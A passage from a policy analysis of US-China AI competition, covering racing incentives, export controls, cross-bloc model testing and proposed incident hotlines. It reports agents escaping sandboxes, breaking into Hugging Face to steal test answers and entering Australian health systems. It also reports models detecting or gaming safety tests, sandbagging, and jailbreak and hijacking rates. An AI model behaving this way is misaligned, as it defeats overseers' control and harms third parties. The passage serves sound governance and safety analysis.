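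Later estimates vary widely. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put China three to twelve months behind and catching up fast, according to a Chinese translation on Huxiu (2026). In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag might reach nine months. A 3% gap in performance and a lag of several months can both be correct, because even an old model scores close to a new one on a test that is easy for both.

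The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, partly by distillation. The committee wants stronger American defences, so it has reason to stress the threat. But if it is right, the scores overstate the competition American laboratories face, because a follower that learns from the leader's outputs will find it hard to overtake.

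All these figures compare released models. Laboratories also have stronger unreleased systems, and outsiders can't say how the two countries compare there. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Even if the American lead is eight months, it is too short to give safety researchers that much time by itself.

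### Rivals as a reason to loosen commitments

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and in November the organisers of a Center for AI Safety statement criticised it for doing so. That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He also cited AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely.

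This shows that developers cite rivalry as a reason, but it is weaker evidence that foreign rivalry is the cause. The "other developer" in the old policy could as easily have been OpenAI as DeepSeek, and a pause would have cost Anthropic revenue whatever China did. Despite competition, Anthropic also made a demanding commitment in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, without waiting for competitors to do the same.

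Governments hear the same argument. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China." There are clearer cases of officials changing course in earlier races. President Eisenhower chose not to hurry the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then made it a priority. An American satellite test failed that December, and another succeeded the next month. Albert Einstein wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one.

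### Racing inside one bloc

Companies would race even if China had no AI industry. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of American firms in an outright race for market share and investors' money, and Amodei agrees that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models such a race, and its results don't depend on the firms' nationality. When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, more of it goes into speed, and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

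This is a strong reply for now. If leaders mostly worry about whoever is in second place, an American laboratory with a domestic competitor a few weeks behind has little reason to cut tests because of a Chinese one eight months behind. The foreign rival matters more once a government tries to slow its own companies. American rules that bound OpenAI and Anthropic equally would remove much of the competitive pressure on both, but every month of delay would bring Chinese laboratories closer. The rival bloc therefore limits how far Washington is willing to slow domestic firms, even if it has little effect on how fast they go now.

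### Spending a lead on caution

A large lead could relieve that pressure, if the leader used it to test more. There is a little experimental support for this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their risk of a setback. Contrary to the predictions made in advance, neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor people's general attitude to risk made a difference.

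In exploratory analysis, participants chose the unsafe option more often after a rival had done so and when they were behind. Being ahead made them more careful, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The setback hurt only the person who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The experiment suggests how people may respond to rivals but provides little evidence about governments.

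A lead can also raise the risk, because the laggard reacts to it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival holds back from risky technology unless it catches up. Between very hostile rivals, this restraint can break down. In an earlier version of that work, as summarised by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap lowers the danger when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. The leader also has to stay ahead while using its lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of losing control as high under a US national project, which would have to stay ahead of other countries, avoid war with them and keep its own systems under control at the same time.

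Self-interest can also support safety even when no developer has a lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint is stable at high risk because a developer that causes a catastrophe also suffers from it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing serves nobody, including the likely winner. It accepts that racing might make sense against an opponent certain to race, but finds that certainty implausible because states can influence what their rivals do. Amodei adds a commercial motive, writing that competitors take more interest in a safety practice when job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it.

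These motives are real, but they depend on how dangerous leaders believe AI is. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand will race in a situation where one that puts it at one in five would stop, and the two blocs may not both be cautious at the same time.

### Do export controls help?

American chip controls are meant to lengthen the US lead over China. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei argued that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for powerful AI would probably fall within those years. He saw no reason to help China's industry during that period. His company would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

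Ahmed links the possible nine-month lag to the controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. So the controls probably slow Chinese labs by months rather than years, though nobody can observe how large the gap would have been without them.

The controls also give Beijing a grievance and a reason to build a separate stack. Armstrong and colleagues' game can be used to weigh the added enmity against the longer lead. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the winner's safety equals its lead in skill divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A policy that raises both the lead and enmity by a fifth therefore leaves safety unchanged. Nobody has measured enmity between the blocs well enough to do this calculation for the real controls.

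The controls seem more likely to be worthwhile if combined with limits on the pace of American laboratories and an attempt to coordinate with China on safety, as Amodei proposes. Without such limits, American companies are likely to use the extra months the controls provide to race one another.

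## Testing the models of a rival bloc

Each bloc is exposed to whatever the other builds, so each has reason to test the other's models as well as its own. The split has not ended such testing so far, though many fear it will. However, one bloc can see much more of its rival's work than its rival can see in return.

Outside tests matter because developers choose what to measure and what to publish. When the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, it published no results on hacking ability, safeguards, or resistance to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It did rate the model's coding, placing it between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) supplied the missing results. It also found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI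 wrote.

### What each level of access allows

If a model refuses to help write a computer virus, a tester who has only the public interface can't tell whether it lacks the skill. The company that runs the model also receives every question and, unless a contract forbids it, could use the questions to prepare its next model.

The developer can remove part of this obstacle by switching off safeguards for the tester. These usually consist of filters that the company runs around the model and refusals trained into it. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with the strongest American systems, it tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters off and the trained refusals still in place. Only the developer can offer this, and it still sees the tester's questions.

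A tester who has a model's weights can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they do. Testers can then attack the model with the same tools that criminals would use, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai. Researchers can also examine the model's internal workings, which an interface hides.

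Access to a model's weights also helps testers deal with sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, clever prompting did not reliably bring out a model's hidden ability, but further training did, even with a single correct demonstration. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was hiding ability.

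Even with the weights, testers can examine only the finished model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, expects some warning signs to appear partway through training and then disappear from view before release. It wants outsiders to see intermediate versions of a model, the training data and a record of how the developer responded to problems, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Apollo has tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during an experimental training run. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the automated grader against the developers' preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version.

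The deepest access an outside tester can get is to the developer's premises and staff. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and pieced together the agents' messages from about 1,300 transcripts. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded investigating how the behaviour arose in training.

Some companies have promised deeper access to evaluators other than their own government. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, which can include a model's internal activity and the versions with the fewest safeguards (summarised in Future of Life Institute, 2025).

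### Who can test whom

Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, as Luong found in *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, so Western institutes can test the leading Chinese models without asking permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on rented servers. It checked its setup by reproducing some of the scores Z.ai had published.

The strongest American models are closed, and Chinese testers can use only the versions on general sale. Some models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, are not on general sale at all.

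| Access | Western testers of Chinese models | Chinese testers of US models |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Yes | Only versions on general sale |
| Safeguards off | Yes, where weights are public | Open-weight models only |
| Weights | Yes, for most leading models | Older or smaller models, such as Meta's Llama |
| Training records | No known case | No known case |
| Staff and premises | No known case | No known case |

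Open weights don't provide the access described in the last two rows, because Chinese companies rarely release their training data and code along with the weights. A few strong Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, don't have open weights.

Western governments were slow to use the access they had. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has operated since 2023, but its first separate assessment of a Chinese model came in July 2026, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in January 2025, according to the article, but the Commerce Department then held the results for months while its leaders hesitated. CAISI's first public report on DeepSeek appeared at the end of that September.

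### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted at the launch that developers could not yet run the model themselves. The institutes therefore presumably used a copy on someone else's servers, and they attributed their narrow selection of tests to how the model was hosted.

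ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76%. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker take over the target. The most capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

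The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5, but Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it network access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

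The institutes called the results preliminary. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than their estimates for other models. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes tested the American models with the outer filters off, so the comparison measures the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. The assessment covered only hacking, not biological weapons or loss of control.

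Seven days was fast compared with the 36 days CAISI took to report on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking and the 22 days it took for GLM-5.2. The longer evaluations also tested more. CAISI ran 19 benchmarks on DeepSeek's models in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions.

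GLM-5.2 did better nine months later. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused to develop an exploit when the task had no obviously criminal purpose, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. A country exposed to a rival's models needs facts like these, and CAISI got them without any help from Z.ai.

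Politics in Washington may now be a bigger obstacle to this testing than anything Beijing has done. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary about the state of CAISI. One director had lasted four days and the next had resigned after three months. Press reports said that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments and that it had stopped publishing findings on Chinese censorship. The letter also raised reports that Kimi K3 had escaped from another tester's environment.

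### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers have also tested American models. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers 18 models. Half were American: four of Meta's open-weight Llama models and five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The laboratory examined seven areas of risk: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. It sorted most results into three zones. Green meant routine use was acceptable, yellow that a model needed stronger safeguards, and red that development or use should stop. No model reached red. Most were yellow for manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out yellow for biological and chemical risks. They ran some tests on Inspect, free software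 that the British institute wrote.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated the study in February with 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. They finished testing by the end of January, weeks after the release of GPT-5.2. They reported new results in five areas, which did not include biological and chemical weapons. In their hacking tests, models solved easy and moderate puzzles but consistently failed those that needed long planning. Testers who can't switch off a model's filters can't be sure how often it failed because it refused the task rather than because it lacked the ability.

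Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the platform tracks hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced the platform's report for early 2026. The report's main finding was that safeguards against misuse were improving across the frontier while safety against loss of control had stalled.

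China's official tests of Chinese models are less useful to outsiders. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, rated the coding safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (then Zhipu), classing two as high-risk and nine as medium-risk. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), CAICT reports most of its results without naming the models, so a foreign government cannot tell which model has which fault.

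### The institutes' network

Government testers have an international body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, set up in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have since dropped "safety" from the name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK is coordinating it in 2026.

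China is not a member. President Xi has promised to cooperate with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through China's own World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Just Security proposes standing joint assessments among America's close partners, possibly with India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan. That would produce more tests, but including Taiwan would probably make it harder for China ever to take part.

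In one of the network's joint exercises, members examined whether models that seem safe in English follow safety rules equally well in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the exercise, and the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every other member except the United States as a participant.

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they had just completed their first guide to good practice. The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, covers tests that software can grade. It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring, score every model in the same way and work hard to draw out a model's best performance.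 It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, measures of how a model tends to behave and studies of how much a model helps a human novice. These areas include most of what matters for catastrophic risk. The guide doesn't cover the simulated network attack that Kimi K3 once completed, because that is a test of an agent.

Even allies disagree about how much to share. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises earlier talks, which left the question open. Canada's institute has since argued for being as open as possible about methods, except for data on weapons and hacking and ways to get around safeguards.

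*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a more detailed scheme with three tiers. The institutes should share standards, testing software and definitions of incidents by default. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, forecasts and results from released models. Results from unreleased models, access to those models and reports of break-ins at AI companies should stay in the country or go only to trusted allies. Thurnherr wrote with friendly institutes in mind, but the first tier could extend to China with little downside, and part of it already has, since Shanghai uses Inspect. Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could leave every institute with the same methods. In the beta-factor model, their mistakes would then have a common cause.

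### Objections to opening up

Governments have real reasons to keep a rival's testers out. To find out whether a model can help make a weapon, testers have to develop ways to get that help from it, and a leak would give those methods to people who want the weapon. Test results may also show a competitor which lines of research are worth pursuing. These objections are strongest for tests of biology and hacking abilities, and weak for tests of whether a model deceives its users or resists being switched off.

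Another worry is that governments will use test results as propaganda. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." Just Security proposes using test results as evidence for restrictions on Chinese models, alongside measures to weaken the companies that make them. Chinese readers notice these motives, as when Huxiu introduced its translation of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report by arguing that the security threats listed there serve to lobby for suppressing China.

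Open weights let anyone who doubts CAISI's figures check some of them by downloading the same model and repeating the public tests. Outsiders cannot do this for closed American models with the filters off. The joint Kimi K3 report is also harder to dismiss as protectionism than one from Washington alone, because a second government signed it.

The remaining objection is that a model may behave differently for a foreign tester. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in its test when asked in Chinese, and 7% in English. Just Security reports that the security company CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt touched on subjects the party considers sensitive. This could be a side effect of training rather than deliberate. But the House Homeland Security Committee is right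 that ordinary tests can miss such differences, since a tester has to think of the topic that triggers them.

Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the firm Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, adds that the ability rose from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months. This weakens domestic and foreign tests alike, so it is a poor reason to refuse foreign testers in particular. If anything, it is a reason to give testers deeper access, because a tester with the weights can examine the model's internals instead of relying on its answers.

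### Testing without trust

Engineers have been working on ways for a developer and a tester to cooperate while each keeps its secrets. The main tool is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. Both sides first agree on the code that will run in it. The hardware then produces a cryptographic statement showing which code is running, a process called attestation. The developer sends in its model and the tester sends in its questions, both encrypted, and only the agreed results come out.

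A first trial in 2024, between Anthropic and the British institute, involved no real secrets. It used GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public set of biology data, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In August 2026 Google let AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with private questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their questions.

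The pilot showed that the method works on a real commercial model, with a computing overhead that MINT Research puts at under 5%. MINT Research says that most of the cost was in legal agreements and code review. But Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model that fits on one chip. The testers still had to trust Google to some extent, because they could not inspect all of its code and its own services signed the attestation. Neither Google nor its partners published a safety score.

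The trust problem would be worse between rival blocs. A Chinese institute testing an American model this way would depend on Intel and Nvidia hardware in an American company's cloud, and an American institute testing a Chinese model would have the same doubts about Huawei hardware. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues) describes a prototype for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. *Auditor in a box* suggests using an open AI model, sealed in an enclave, as the auditor, and is meant for distrustful states as well as friendly laboratories. Both approaches still require trusting whoever made the chip.

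A third country could host the enclave or run the tests itself. Singapore has the most relevant experience, since it helped lead the network's language exercise and has tested a closed American model without seeing its weights. But it is also a founding signatory of Pax Silica, so Beijing might not regard it as neutral. No third country seems to have tested leading models from both blocs with equally deep access, so the idea is promising but largely untried.

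### How much testing the split has prevented

The split has done little to stop Western institutes from testing Chinese models after their release. The institutes had the weights of most leading Chinese models, and mainly lacked money, staff and political permission. Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), including regular tests of Chinese models.

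The split has hindered Chinese testers more than American ones. Chinese testers can measure how American products behave, but not how capable the strongest American models are with the filters off. The split is not the only cause. The engineers behind Google's pilot know of no developer that has ever given an outside evaluator a frontier model's weights to keep the test questions secret, which means American companies withhold them from allies too. Even a friendlier US government would probably have done no more than let Chinese institutes test with the filters off.

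The larger loss is in testing before release. American companies let the British and American institutes examine some models early, but no comparable arrangement lets either bloc examine the other's. A test after release is still useful for a closed model, because the company can withdraw the model or repair its filters, but it may come too late for an open-weight model. CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank, wants the US government to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each Chinese release, but by then thousands of people could have downloaded the weights. The Kimi K3 report came out four days before the weights were due, when Moonshot could still have changed its plans, though neither institute had the power to force it to.

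Neither bloc gives the other's testers access to its developers' training records or staff, the sources they would use to look for signs that a developer is losing control of its systems. The split has probably blocked access that might otherwise have developed, since outsiders have only recently begun to get such access from companies in their own bloc. If Beijing adopts the limits on foreign access it was considering in August, Western testers could also lose access to the weights of Chinese models, and the two sides would then have about equally little access to each other's models.

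## Sharing warnings of AI incidents and near misses

Accidents reveal dangers that testers did not think to look for. A bloc that hears about its rival's accidents can fix the same faults in its own systems before they cause harm. Critics of the split argue that it cuts off these warnings, so each bloc repeats mistakes the other has already made.

The argument assumes that the two blocs' systems are similar enough to have the same faults. It also assumes that companies and governments would pass warnings on if relations were better, and that the other side would believe them and act in time.

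### Alerts, reports and lessons

Warnings about AI accidents come in different forms, and rivals have different reasons for withholding each.

An alert goes out while an incident is still under way. Suppose AI agents escape from an American laboratory and start attacking power companies in several countries. Chinese engineers who quickly learn which flaws the agents exploit can fix them, and Chinese officials who learn that nobody ordered the attack are less likely to retaliate. An alert therefore limits the damage and lowers the chance of accidental war. But the sender has to admit that it has lost control before it knows much about what happened. It also reveals how capable its agents are and gives the other side grounds to blame it for anything else that goes wrong around the same time.

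Companies report incidents to a regulator, usually within a legal deadline. The regulator can compare cases from several companies, spot a fault they share and order a repair, so a company can't hide a problem that others also have. Fear of fines, lawsuits and lost customers can make companies reluctant to report. Reports rarely reach other countries unless the government that receives them passes them on, and it may prefer to keep a flaw in a rival's software secret and use it for spying.

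Lessons from near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, spread slowly through technical papers, conferences and visits. Near misses are usually more common than disasters and often come from the same faults, so engineers who study them can remove a fault before it kills anyone. They are also the easiest to hide, since people outside the laboratory may not know that anything happened. A useful account of a near miss explains how the model got round its restrictions, and competitors may also learn from it how the developer trained the model.

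### How much a warning can prevent

The value of a warning depends on how much the blocs have in common. In the earlier two-bloc example, where half of each bloc's risk came from a shared cause, the chance that both failed was 2.6%. If the shared cause always strikes one bloc first, and a prompt warning saves the second bloc half the time, that chance drops to about 1.3%.

The weakest-link risk, however, stays at 7.3%, because a warning sent after the first failure comes too late. Only lessons from near misses can lower it. If engineers learned enough from near misses to remove the shared flaw half the time, the risk would fall to 6.1%.

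Neither kind of warning helps with faults that only one bloc has. Differences between the blocs' AI stacks protect the world against a common failure, but they also make shared lessons less useful. For weakest-link dangers, such as an engineered pathogen, the most valuable warnings are also the easiest for laboratories to keep secret.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and used it to leave their sealed test environment. According to Chatham House, they moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with an internet connection, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and stole the answers to the test. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took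 part.

By 24 July both companies had published blog posts about the break-in, but the posts gave few details. On 25 September Fortune was still reporting new findings, including that the agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

Washington and Beijing had no dedicated channel for AI incidents at the time. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, wrote in early September that the two governments had held no official AI talks since May 2024. Chinese officials therefore probably learned about the break-in from the blog posts and the press. Chinese laboratories publish models on Hugging Face, so they had a direct interest in what the agents had touched.

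The blog posts were enough to pass on the general lesson, since any laboratory in Shanghai or Beijing could read them and check whether its own test machines had a route to the internet. But the outside investigation at OpenAI left out how the behaviour arose in training, which is what another developer would most want to know. American competitors could not learn that from the investigation either, so commercial secrecy explains this gap better than the split into rival blocs does.

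The split would matter more if agents broke into a government's systems. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack. Chinese officials who found an American model inside a health ministry's servers would probably assume espionage, and a quick, believable explanation would be very important.

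### Kimi K3's escape from a British test

Some weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, reports spread that a Chinese model had escaped while Western testers were running it. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox*, an AI-written summary of news reports, describes how Kimi K3 exploited a configuration flaw in a UK test environment and reached the internet. Frontier Security disclosed the escape, which caused no direct harm.

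The news crossed the Atlantic quickly and reached Congress by August in Khanna's letter. It is much less clear whether anyone sent Moonshot the technical details, from which it would have learned something about its model's persistence.

The more useful lesson, for testers, was that a badly configured sandbox (a sealed environment for running untrusted software) is dangerous whichever country's model is inside it. Chinese and Western testers use some of the same tools, such as Inspect. A warning about how a model got out could therefore help people in both blocs, even though their chips and models differ.

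The OECD's monitor classed the escape as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody was harmed. An alert system with a similar threshold would not have reported it.

### The US-China incident channel

On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. At their Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel.

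*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both governments' statements, which differ slightly. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. China's State Council wrote "AI incidents", although the White House had said both leaders agreed on the new term. Washington promised a further exchange "by November", and Beijing promised one "in November".

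China's foreign ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Warnings about a military AI accident might therefore go through a different line from warnings about a civilian one, and nobody has explained which line officials should use when they can't yet tell which kind of accident it is.

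Bessent gave a little more detail on 10 November, before the leaders met again. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and said the wider dialogue would help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems."

A week later, EconoTimes found nothing public about who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. Each of these gaps could make the channel fail:

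- Without an agreed threshold, silence is hard to interpret. If both governments had promised to report any AI agent that enters a foreign network, for example, a failure to call would be a breach. With no such promise, each official decides alone, and embarrassment favours saying nothing.
- Whoever answers needs to understand the message. A diplomat on night duty may not know what it means that an agent has copied its own weights, and may pass on a garbled version.
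- An alert can cause alarm if the receiver has no agreed next step. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November does not seem to have settled any of this. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two sides reached a general agreement on guardrails but did not define superintelligence. Bessent's account the next day, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), covered chips and human control of military decisions but did not mention the channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

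Governments also can't share warnings about incidents they don't know about. OpenAI's staff were in a position to learn about the Hugging Face break-in before any official, and Lim and Kok note that the plan doesn't involve the private sector. Unless companies have to report incidents quickly to their own governments, the officials at either end of the line may first hear about them from the news.

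### Calls that nobody answered

The existing crisis lines between the United States and China have a poor record. The two governments set up a hotline between Beijing and Washington in 1998. According to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, nobody picked up when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, or when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island in 2001. A military line, the Defense Telephone Link, followed in 2008. Calls on it require 48 hours' notice, and China left it unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the spy balloon dispute of 2023.

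The 1999 embassy bombing is an uncomfortable precedent for AI. The United States accidentally killed Chinese citizens, and American officials wanted to explain. The telephone worked, but Chinese leaders either did not want to talk or had not decided what to say. If an American model escaped and damaged Chinese hospitals, both governments would be in much the same position.

Hotlines between rival powers have had some success. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, describes how General Mark Milley reportedly used the U.S.-China military hotline in 2020 to reassure a Chinese counterpart who feared a surprise American attack. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown that diplomatic telegrams were too slow. Leaders used it during the Six Day War and later crises, and a 1971 agreement added a duty to report nuclear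 accidents. Ruhl suggests a similar agreement for AI, which might also cover notice of large training runs. He concedes that hotlines are hard to evaluate, because most crisis messages are secret and nobody can know what would have happened without the hotline.

### A line in daily use

Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote their proposal between the Beijing summit in May and the September agreement, and designed it to avoid the problems of the old lines. Their voluntary channel would link only the two leading countries. Civilian agencies would run it, because governments tend to suspend military contacts first when relations sour. On the American side, the State Department could lead, with technical help from CAISI. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator.

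The two sides would use the line for routine technical exchanges as well as emergencies, which seems the most valuable part of the design. People who talk every month know each other's names and vocabulary, and they notice when a regular call doesn't come. The two sides could also use routine exchanges to share lessons from near misses like the Kimi K3 escape. An emergency-only line probably would not cover them, since Karson and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response.

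They would limit messages to technical facts and leave out attribution, intelligence and attacks that one government blames on the other. That keeps arguments off the line, but in the first hours of an attack by AI agents, when both sides most need to talk, nobody may know whether a government launched it. The rule would work better if officials could call first and move the matter elsewhere once evidence of a deliberate attack appeared.

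Beijing might demand concessions for taking part, as it has for earlier channels. Karson and Koh answer that neither government can use the channel as leverage if both expect to benefit from it. They see signs that both do. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos changed attitudes in Washington, and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua researcher, told Lim and Kok that an alert system needs only shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust.

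The proposal is inexpensive and sensible, but because the channel is voluntary, governments can choose what to report. A government will report an accident when it expects the other side to find out anyway or fears that the harm will spread. It has far less reason to report a near miss inside a closed laboratory. CAISI would also need steadier leadership than it has had this year.

### Few countries have reports to share

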